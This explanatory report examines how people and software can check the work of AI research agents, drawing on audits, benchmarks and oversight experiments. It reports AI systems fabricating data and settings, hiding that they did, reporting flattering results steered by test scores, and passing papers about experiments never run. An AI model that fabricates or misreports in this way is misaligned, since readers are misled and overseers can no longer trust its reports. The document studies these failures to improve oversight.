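| Data leakage | Letting test data influence training | None, but both systems sometimes changed the data without disclosing it |
| Metric misuse | Reporting whichever measure of success looks best | No deliberate misuse, but arbitrary choices |
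| Reporting only the best run | Trying several methods on the test data and reporting the top scorer | Both systems leaned towards high test scores |

The researchers invented a task so that it couldn't have been in the AI models' training data. The systems had to work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. For example, a rule might accept a sequence only if it has exactly three triangles and its fourth shape is red.

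To test benchmark choice, the researchers offered The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under random names and asked for four. In some runs they also gave the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for easier datasets. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels with those scores and 18.0% without them. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets listed in 82.4% of the runs in which it chose any, although the order was random each time. A reader of the resulting paper would see four datasets and have no reason to ask about the other 16.

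To test for data leakage, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test set. A system that had learned the true rule would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest cheating. Neither system used the test data in training. But The AI Scientist v2 scored above the ceiling in five of its 20 runs, including three scores of 100%. In these five runs it had used only part of the data or made up a dataset, and its papers sometimes didn't mention this. Agent Laboratory did much the same in two of its 20 runs and disclosed neither. The researchers could tell that a score of 100% was absurd because they knew how many labels were wrong, which readers of an ordinary paper wouldn't know.

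The test for metric misuse used two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to sequences with varied shapes and the other to those with varied colours. The researchers flipped labels so that one measure came out lower. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, even when it gave the lower score. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs and substituted its own measures.

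### What happened when the test scores were reversed

Both systems make several attempts at an experiment, and a scoring step then picks which one to develop or report. To find out whether test scores influenced that choice, Luo and colleagues used 20 research projects with five attempts each. In every project, the five attempts ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data.

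They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else, so the attempt with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score, and vice versa. A scoring step that ignored the test data would have kept making the same choices.

| Attempt the system chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
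|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 trials. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst attempt before the reversal and chose it about half the time afterward. The percentages show that the test scores affected what the systems picked. They don't show how often these systems report a bad method in normal use, because the reversal is artificial. A method that does badly in training and very well on the test would make most researchers suspicious.

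Such selection inflates results even when nobody falsifies a number. If five methods would each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, their scores on a test of 100 questions will still differ by luck, and the highest will average about 75%. A paper that reports only the highest-scoring method will therefore overstate its accuracy by about five points. An execution log, the record of what the AI did, would reveal this only if it included the other four attempts. *ProbeAudit* (2026) points out that a record of only the winning experiment can't show whether the evidence supported the choice or the system was lucky.

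### What an auditor can find in the paper alone

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect the four faults afterwards. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The auditor was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received rules about what to look for. It judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, the execution logs and the code.

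| Fault | Right, paper alone | Right, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Reporting only the best run | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

Guessing would have been right half the time, so the paper alone was almost useless to this auditor. With the logs and code, it caught 78.3% of the faults, up from 47.0%. A 2026 version of the study reports a larger improvement, from 53.7% to 81.5%, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*

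Because the auditor was a language model, these results show what information the papers lacked but don't measure how well human reviewers would do. An expert might question an odd choice of datasets that Gemini accepted, or might stop reading the logs after an hour. Earlier sections describe how often people miss silent defects even in short programs they can read in full.

The low score for leakage may partly result from how the researchers built the test. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted them. For leakage, they describe changing the code and the logs, but not the paper. If they left the papers unchanged, no auditor could have found the leakage by reading them. This is realistic, since a mistake in dividing the data need not change the write-up.

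The 30% false alarm rate would be a serious problem because most papers wouldn't have the fault. Suppose 100 papers in 1,000 do. With logs and code, the auditor would flag 78 of those and 270 of the 900 sound papers. People would have to investigate all 348 to confirm 78 faults, so only about 22% of the warnings would be right. If the auditor had only the papers, about 11% would be right, hardly better than the 10% expected from picking papers at random.

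### Audits of newer systems

Luo and colleagues tested systems built on models that are now well out of date. The main later audit, *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026), tested seven newer models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, on 33 research tasks that nobody could complete honestly. For example, a data file might contain column headings but no data. The right response was to stop and explain the problem. Human annotators read each report and the record of how the model produced it.

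Problems were found in 34.2% of the 231 runs, and 15.6% of the runs were classed as outright misconduct. Every model had at least one such failure, from 1 in 33 tasks for Claude to 12 in 33 for Kimi. The problems were concentrated in a few kinds of task, each with 21 runs.

| What the task tested | Runs with a problem |
|---|---|
| Keeping to a required tool or protocol that wasn't available | 95% |
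| Admitting that data were missing | 81% |
| Writing up a procedure from incomplete notes | 62% |
| Not treating a correlation as a cause | 52% |
| Not using test data during development | 0% |
| Not reporting only the flattering measures | 0% |

The last two rows agree with the 2025 audit, which found no leakage and no deliberate misuse of metrics. Yang and colleagues suggest that models have learned the well-known rules of data science but not when to stop. Their agent was simple and had no scoring step for choosing between attempts, so their audit doesn't show whether newer systems still favour the run with the best test score. The tasks were also designed as traps, so 34.2% is not an estimate of how often AI-written papers are unsound.

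All seven models made up data when the data were missing, and differed only in whether they disclosed it. In one run, Claude reported loading 2,400 rows from an empty file, then wrote a maintenance schedule for four machines that didn't exist. The schedule was detailed and consistent, so a reader would have had to open the data file to discover that the machines were made up.

Disclosure affects what a final check can catch, because a reader who is told that data were invented can reject the report. When Yang and colleagues took the pressure to complete the task out of the instructions, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The models made up data as often as before but disclosed it much more often.

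In other runs, the intermediate steps contained a warning that was missing from the report. Gemini wrote in its code that it might need another method to separate the effect of advertising from that of earlier sales, but it used a simpler method and claimed a return of about 1,099% on the advertising. Kimi found a sudden jump in some flame-speed measurements, which could have been a measurement error, and presented it as the boundary between two kinds of combustion. Someone reading the code or the working notes could have caught either mistake.

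Reading the AI's own account of its work doesn't always expose the problem, though. When asked to turn incomplete laboratory notes into a full procedure, Kimi filled the gaps with specific settings, such as a centrifuge speed of 4,000 revolutions per minute, and attributed them to the literature. A reviewer who trusted that explanation would be misled. Catching the problem requires comparing the procedure with the original notes.

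Automated reviewers may not catch such work either. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents wrote papers about experiments they had never run, and AI review systems accepted up to 82% of them. Some reviewers raised integrity concerns but still gave the paper a passing score.

Human researchers make many of the same mistakes. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) cites a check of 100 highly cited papers on medical imaging, which found inconsistent performance figures in about 30% of them. Readers could detect these errors from the papers alone, because the figures couldn't all be true at once. A check of the final output can work well for contradictions like these, but it can't detect that a consistent set of figures came from the wrong data.

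### How errors add up over five stages

A calculation with invented values shows how much it can matter where people check. If the AI makes an error 4% of the time at each of the five stages of the blood pressure review, and errors at different stages are independent, then all five stages are right in 0.96⁵, or 81.5%, of reports. The other 18.5% contain at least one error.

If the team reads only the finished reports and catches 30% of the flawed ones, 12.9% of all reports are still flawed. If the team instead checks the output of every stage and catches 70% of the errors there, the chance that a stage leaves an uncaught error drops from 4% to 1.2%, and 5.9% of reports are flawed.

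That assumes people read everything they approve. In general,

share of flawed reports = 1 − (1 − p × (1 − r × c))⁵

As in the earlier rule, p is the chance of an error at one stage and c is the chance that a check reveals it. The new term, r, is the share of stage outputs that people read.

| What people check | r | Reports still flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 18.5% |
| The final report only | – | 12.9% |
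| Every stage, reading everything | 1 | 5.9% |
| Every stage, reading one output in four | 0.25 | 15.4% |

With these values, a team that approves every stage but reads only a quarter of what it approves does worse than one that reads only the final report. It would have to read about 45% of the stage outputs to match the final check. The team's records would show five approvals per review however much of the output it read, and its manager would probably assume that 5.9% of the reports were flawed.

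A team can also check both the stage outputs and the final report. If it reads one stage output in four and then catches 30% of the flawed reports that remain, 10.8% of reports are still flawed. The approvals do harm mainly when they lead people to think they no longer need to read the report.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Confusing terminology, for example, might cause mistakes in both the search and the screening, which would concentrate errors in fewer reports. In the extreme case, where the AI gets either all five stages wrong or none, only 4% of reports would be flawed before any checking. The advantage of stage checks also depends on assuming that they catch 70% of errors and that a final check catches only 30%. A final check that caught 68% of flawed reports would do as well as reading every stage and take far less time. In some fields, a final check can catch nearly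 all errors.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the clearest example. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or an AI writes both a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the ones before. People don't have to read the steps, and mainly have to confirm that the formal statement of the theorem means what they intended.

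The Riemann hypothesis is a famous conjecture about a function closely linked to the prime numbers. Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Claude's help and published the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, which would take a person many years to read. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct.

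The communities established that the formal statement was right, the code compiled, the code proved that exact statement, and the proof was valid. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved matched the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives a running time of about 28 minutes for one checker and just over three minutes for another.

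#### What people still have to check

The statement takes one line. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number other than 1 or a negative even number, then that number's real part is ½. Loeffler and Stoll published a formal version in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted the wording to suit the proof.

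Even a line this short needs expert attention. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the first version that Loeffler announced didn't exclude the number 1, where the zeta function is undefined but Lean assigns it a value. Two mathematicians noticed the omission. It was harmless because the assigned value is about −0.977, but if it had been zero, the formal statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the real hypothesis.

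Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a simpler example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone might state this in Lean for all natural numbers a, b and c, forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. A mistranslation that happens to be true is more dangerous, because an AI could prove it and the checkers would accept the proof.

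Some statements are too long to check easily this way. Xena describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial definitions.

People also have to trust the checkers. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents have become very good at finding flaws in such software, including the kernel. Lean now comes with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction if standard set theory is sound. Its creator, Breitner, hopes that a bug in one checker won't occur in another (*Riemann con leche*, 2026).

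#### The manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and broke a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors.

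About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did. According to *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI had warned that some results without Lean code "could have issues". The withdrawals alone are weak evidence that Lean helps, since all three came from a single error, which could easily have affected only manuscripts without code by chance. The better argument for Lean is that a proof with a wrong sign in one step would normally fail to compile.

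Xena reports that for around 38 of 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. A reader who saw only the words "checked in Lean" could easily believe that a computer had confirmed the main claim.

### When checking the result is enough

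A proof's validity does not depend on how it was found. If Claude tried a thousand bad arguments before finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the proof would still be valid. But a test score that a system picked from a thousand attempts is much weaker evidence than the same score from a single attempt, even if the papers reporting them are identical.

Checking the final output is enough when the output contains everything that determines whether it is right, and people can reliably check all of it against what they wanted. The Lean proof meets both conditions. OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts met only the first, because an ordinary written proof sets out its whole argument and an expert can find a wrong sign by reading it, but experts can't quickly read 722 papers that carefully. The papers by Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 failed the first condition because they left out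 facts that a reader needed, so more time or better software would not have helped anyone who had only the paper.

Most research outputs combine claims that people can verify from the report with claims they can't.

| Claim in the blood pressure report | What a person needs to verify it |
|---|---|
| The pooled estimate follows from the trial figures | The report, if it lists the figures |
| Each figure matches the trial it came from | The published trials |
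| The AI excluded only trials that didn't qualify | The list of exclusions and the excluded papers |
| The search found every eligible trial | The search record and an independent search |
| The AI didn't choose the analysis for its result | A plan made beforehand, or a log of every analysis it ran |

Software can settle the first claim almost completely by recalculating the estimate from the figures. The result would match the reported estimate even with the large trial missing, because the recalculation uses only the figures that were included.

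## How to keep checks on the intermediate stages

Someone has to check the records behind the blood pressure report, and keep checking after twenty reviews have gone well. A team can stop the pipeline for approval, question people about work they have approved, ask for a person's judgement before showing them the AI's, or measure how well people check by using random samples and planted errors. Of these measures, only approval stops seem to have been tested on whole research projects.

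### Gates in a social science pipeline

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a pipeline called HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research), which turns a dataset into a draft paper. It stops at three gates, where a person approves the research question, the identification strategy (the argument for treating a pattern in the data as cause and effect) and the decision to publish. The person gives the first two approvals before seeing the final estimates, so they can't choose a question or method because it gave a striking result.

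HLER also uses fixed programs, rather than the language model, to build the dataset and run the statistics. The comparison pipeline used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the same prompts for the reasoning tasks both pipelines shared. But there the model wrote its own code for the data and statistics, and the work moved from stage to stage without human involvement.

The experiment had 280 runs. In the main part, each pipeline ran 25 times on each of four datasets: UK Biobank, two surveys of Chinese households and older adults, and population registers from Qing-dynasty China. Three experts judged every run by majority vote.

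| Share of runs | No gates, model-written code | Gates and fixed code |
|---|---|---|
| The data could answer the question | 37% | 83% |
| The case for cause and effect was credible | 31% | 65% |
| Results, text and references were consistent | 29% | 78% |
| Counted as a critical failure | 72% | 16% |

Invented references and facts were the main fault in 21 of the 72 failures without gates and in 3 of the 16 with them.

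#### What counted as a success

Zhu and colleagues counted a gated run as a success if the person at a gate refused to approve a flawed paper. That is why only 16% of gated runs counted as critical failures, although 35% failed on identification, meaning their case for cause and effect was not credible. At least 19 of the 100 gated runs must have ended in such a refusal.

In one of these cases, the AI compared rural and urban residents to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation. The comparison works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the scheme, but a statistical test showed that they had diverged before the scheme began. The AI's early drafts understated the problem. The person at the publication gate refused to approve the paper.

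Calling this a success is reasonable, since a gate is there to stop bad work, but it means the 16% measures how often a flawed paper got through, not how often the pipeline produced one. If every run that failed a criterion counted as a failure, the gated rate would be at least 35%, which would probably still be a large improvement on 72%.

In the insurance example, the bad test result appeared at the identification stage, but the project continued through several drafts and stopped only at the last gate. Zhu and colleagues switched all three gates on or off together, so the experiment can't show how much the two earlier ones contributed. A publication gate checks the final output, and people tend to keep that check anyway.

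#### People or fixed code?

To separate the two changes, Zhu and colleagues ran another 80 trials on the two Chinese surveys.

| Runs that failed | Human gates | No gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Model-written code | 9 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

In total, 13 of 40 runs failed with human gates and 21 of 40 without them. When the same 80 runs are grouped by code, 11 of 40 failed with fixed code and 23 of 40 without it. Fixed code therefore seems to have helped at least as much as the gates did, and the difference for gates is small enough that it could be chance.

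In Zhu and colleagues' study, gates prevented 15 failures per 100 runs when the code was fixed and 25 when it wasn't, so each measure may partly make up for the absence of the other. They suggest instead that gates and fixed code may reinforce each other, because removing both raised the failure rate by more than the two separate removals added together. With 20 runs per condition, neither interpretation is secure.

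It is also unclear how the fixed code helped. In the main experiment, data-processing errors were the main fault in just one failed run of each pipeline. The experts recorded only the most serious fault in each run, so other failed runs may also have had data errors. Alternatively, the fixed code may have helped by keeping the reported numbers consistent with the calculated ones.

The largest gap for studying oversight drift is that nobody measured the gatekeepers' attention. Zhu and colleagues don't know how long the gatekeepers spent at each gate, what they looked at, or whether another person would have made the same decisions. The results also can't show what would happen after a hundred approvals. Each run took 20 to 25 minutes and cost between $0.80 and $1.50 in model fees, but the main burden of a gate is probably the person's time, which the study doesn't report.

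### A formula for dividing effort

Zhu and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of how much effort to spend at a gate and how much on general oversight of the whole workflow. Let s be the share of effort spent at the gate. In simplified notation, the quality of the work at one stage is given by

log quality = constant + w × (1 − s) − χ × n × e^(−g × s)

Here w is the productivity of general oversight, and g is the productivity of effort at the gate. The AI produces n candidate outputs at this stage, such as possible research questions, and χ (chi) is larger when the candidates are closer in quality. The last term is the burden of sorting through them. Effort at the gate reduces this burden, but each extra hour reduces it by less than the one before.

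The best share is the one at which moving a little more effort to the gate gains exactly as much as it loses elsewhere:

s = ln(χ × n × g ÷ w) ÷ g

The table uses invented values, with χ = 2 and g = 3.

| Candidates (n) | Productivity of general oversight (w) | Best share of effort at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 2 | 60% |
| 5 | 2 | 90% |
| 1 | 6 | 0% |

In the last row, general oversight is so productive that the stage should have no gate. The model therefore has no built-in assumption that human gates are always worthwhile.

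The model is more useful for thinking about the trade-off than for setting a timetable, because nobody has measured its quantities. It treats effort at the gate as real attention, so it leaves out the habits that make people approve without reading. It also implies that the gate deserves less effort when the AI's candidates vary more in quality, though a supervisor might expect the opposite. This follows from the assumption that the burden grows with χ.

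The model also predicts that gates help most on material unlike the AI's training data. The failure rate fell furthest, from 88% to 16%, on the Qing registers, a dataset for which a search of the medical database PubMed found only two results. But it fell least, from 64% to 20%, on the next most obscure dataset, the survey of older adults, so only one dataset supports the prediction.

### Testing whether people understand what they approved

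A gate records that someone approved the work, but not whether they understood it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that companies developing the most advanced AI test that understanding directly. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and would question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis.

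The auditor studies the code, results and records before meeting the team for up to about 90 minutes. The team gets too little notice to learn the material from scratch. Team members may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer for them. For every important aspect, at least one of them has to give an adequate answer. They need a thorough grasp of the design, the implementation and the process, and good familiarity with the findings and the analysis. They don't have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since experts in general can't.

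The team can pass, pass with conditions, or fail. If it fails, the company pauses releases that depend on the work until the team has filled the gaps in its understanding. After repeated failures, the company suspends the whole unit's authority to release. Individuals face no penalty, partly because fear of one would give them more reason to fake their understanding.

There is no evidence yet on whether this works. The proposal's two worked examples are fictional, and nobody has run a pilot. The suggested pilot of 22 audits over three months would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting setup. If it found no gaps, that could mean either that the staff understood their work or that the audits were bad at exposing what they didn't know.

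The proposal cites a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. An audit might therefore change behaviour even in teams the auditor never selects. However, the experiments on process accountability described earlier gave mixed results.

In the blood pressure review, an auditor could ask which patients an extracted figure covers, or why the AI excluded a 2,000-patient trial. A supervisor who had read only the report would struggle to answer. But a supervisor could explain the exclusion rule correctly without knowing that the AI had misapplied it. The audit tests understanding, and under its grading rules errors of scientific judgement don't count as failures of comprehension, so a team would still need someone to check the figures.

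### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people at the moment of decision so that they have to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, with examples such as using checklists and considering an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. At the selection stage of a review, a person could read each abstract and record "include", "exclude" or "unclear" before the AI's verdict appeared.

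Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of forcing with 199 online workers. For each picture of a meal, the workers chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Workers under forcing either answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click to see it. Other workers saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

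| Choosing the ingredient | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI misled people, forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy they lost, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The figures imply that forcing lowered accuracy by about five points when the AI was right. Average accuracy barely changed, so a team that measured only the average would see no reason to use forcing.

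The three designs didn't differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second delay. Some evidence for answering first comes from the teaching experts described earlier, who scored videos before seeing an AI's scores and rarely moved their own scores towards the errors planted in the AI's.

#### Why people may not keep using it

Buçinca and colleagues found that people handled the AI's errors worse with designs they liked or trusted more. This is the usual evidence that users dislike the designs that protect them best, but the average dislike was mild. People rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance, although they found the forcing designs more complex. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a stronger warning that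 users making routine decisions "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands".

Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best substitute from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. On the simpler task of choosing the ingredient, the two groups gained about equally.

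*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by de Jong and colleagues in which people engaged with cognitive forcing when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI. If reviewers do the same, cognitive forcing will protect them least on the hardest trials, where they may need it most.

Most of this evidence comes from single sessions. De Jong warns that people may learn to answer a repeated prompt without thinking, as they do with security warnings. The extra time is also hard to defend in a workplace that rewards speed, especially if a rival tool gives the same answers without the delay. Experts may find it tedious to wait for advice they can already evaluate, while beginners may need the practice.

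If reviewers judge every abstract before seeing the AI's verdict, the team loses much of the time the AI was supposed to save. Reviewers could instead do this for a random sample, which would also provide an independent test of the AI.

### Random samples and planted errors

The supervisor in the earlier example found errors in 2% of the figures and took that to be the AI's true error rate, which was 5%. A team can estimate both the true error rate and the catch rate, though ordinary checking reveals neither.

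Suppose the AI extracts 1,000 figures over several reviews, and the usual checker finds 20 real errors. A colleague has also secretly added 50 entries with known errors, and the checker catches 20 of those, a catch rate of about 40%. If the checker is equally good at finding real errors, the AI made about 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50 of them, and about 30 remain.

The team can test this by having an experienced reviewer extract a random sample of 200 of the 1,000 figures from the original papers without seeing the AI's answers. If 10 of the AI's figures are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, which agrees with the first method.

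| Method | Result | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Checker catches 20 of 50 | Catch rate of 40% | 28% to 54% |
| Random sample | 10 of 200 figures are wrong | Error rate of 5% | 3% to 9% |

If the sample had shown an error rate of 10%, the team would have had reason to suspect that its planted errors were easier to find than the real ones. This could easily happen, since the workers who checked greenhouse gas figures caught 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of figures that broke the definitions. A team that planted only misspellings and measured a catch rate of 82% would estimate that the AI had made 24 errors instead of 50.

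Planting errors also makes errors more common, so people may be more alert than usual and the measured catch rate may be too high. Spreading a few planted errors over several months would reduce this problem, but the team would wait longer for a reliable estimate. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before the analysis.

A random sample avoids these difficulties but takes skilled time. At 15 minutes per figure, the sample of 200 takes 50 hours, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000. It also works poorly for rare faults. If a fraction f of items is faulty, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one faulty item is

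1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* calculates that, at a 5% failure rate, an auditor needs 45 random audits for a 90% chance of finding a failure. Rarer errors require larger samples: if one in 500 of the AI's trial exclusions is wrong, a sample of 100 exclusions has only an 18% chance of containing a mistake, and a team would need about 1,150 for a 90% chance.

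It may therefore be better to check first the exclusions where mistakes are most likely or most harmful, such as large trials whose abstracts don't mention blood pressure. A sample chosen this way can't give the overall error rate. The audit proposal recommends choosing some work by risk and some at random, so that auditors can still follow the trend.

Researchers have often planted errors to measure how well people check, but nobody seems to have tested whether planting them regularly keeps a research team alert. A related proposal, which the audit paper calls "oversight red-teaming", is to direct an AI to sabotage research and see whether a company's normal oversight catches it. As proposed, this would mainly test automated oversight rather than people.

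### What builders and employers owe the checker

All these measures take time, and the person checking the work often can't decide how much time they have or what records the AI keeps. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that the companies that build AI agents and the organisations that use them should share the burden. To intervene effectively, people need a way to control the system, such as a pause button, but they also need to know its limits and see what it is doing so that they can tell when to use that control.

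Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory includes a case of a right answer from a wrong method. The researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the result fell within the accepted range. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only by examining how the agent had worked.

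Examining an agent's work can be slow even for a simple task. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Passi and Singh want builders to let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and to show a few useful signs of trouble instead of everything.

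The laboratory had one such sign for a task about how flies walk. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so a plot of their positions should show two lines moving in opposite directions. If it doesn't, something is wrong. But the plot can still look plausible when every label is attached to the wrong video frame, which can happen when an agent moves data between a programming language that counts from zero and one that counts from one.

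On this account, employers should give checkers time, training and the authority to stop an agent or demand a rerun. Employers should also secure access to a tool's logs before adopting it, and treat a wrong method as an incident to report. Otherwise the checker may become a "moral crumple zone", a term Passi and Singh borrow for a person who takes the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

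The fruit fly case is good evidence that such errors happen, but it comes from a team whose job was to evaluate agents, so it had more reason than most to look for them. Passi and Singh didn't test their recommendations. Passi also co-wrote the position paper on oversight and the interview study of developers discussed earlier, so the three works aren't fully independent support for the same view.

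Cochrane puts more weight on the individual. Cochrane Canada's *What factors should you consider when deciding whether to use AI tools* tells researchers that they are "ultimately responsible" for their research, including the decision to use AI. This is compatible with Passi and Singh's position, since readers need someone to answer for a review and that person needs records and time. But if a tool keeps no list of excluded studies, Cochrane's rule gives the team a reason not to use it, while Passi and Singh would also hold the builder responsible for its design.

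### The case for fewer human checks

Some researchers would rather put the effort into automated checks. People read more slowly than AI writes, and on some tasks they catch far less, as Anthropic's test with dangerous commands showed. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, fixed code helped at least as much as human gates. Even Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their practical value if users have to review every action.

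A few groups want to automate AI research completely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* mentions one research agenda with no human inspections and a startup, Recursive, that uses automated review to detect when an AI has scored highly without doing the intended task. The paper argues that nobody has proved AI review adequate, so it can't replace human understanding. It adds that both groups acknowledge that safety is unsolved.

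That reply sets a higher standard for automated checks than for human ones. Nobody has proved human review adequate either, and people missed many of the errors in the experiments described earlier. The stronger objection is that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI it checks. This applies much less to a fixed program that recalculates an estimate than to a language model that judges whether a trial qualifies. An AI reviewer can also raise many false alarms, as the auditor that had logs and code did.

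A team could measure how much a human check adds to a software check by giving both the same planted errors. Suppose it plants 40 wrong exclusions. The software catches 30 and a person catches 16, but the software also caught 12 of those 16, so the person adds four. If reading the exclusions takes the person 40 hours, each extra catch takes ten hours. That is worthwhile if the catch is a large trial that would change the conclusion, but probably not if it is a small one that wouldn't. If the person read only the exclusions that the software tends to get wrong, the same four catches might take far less time.
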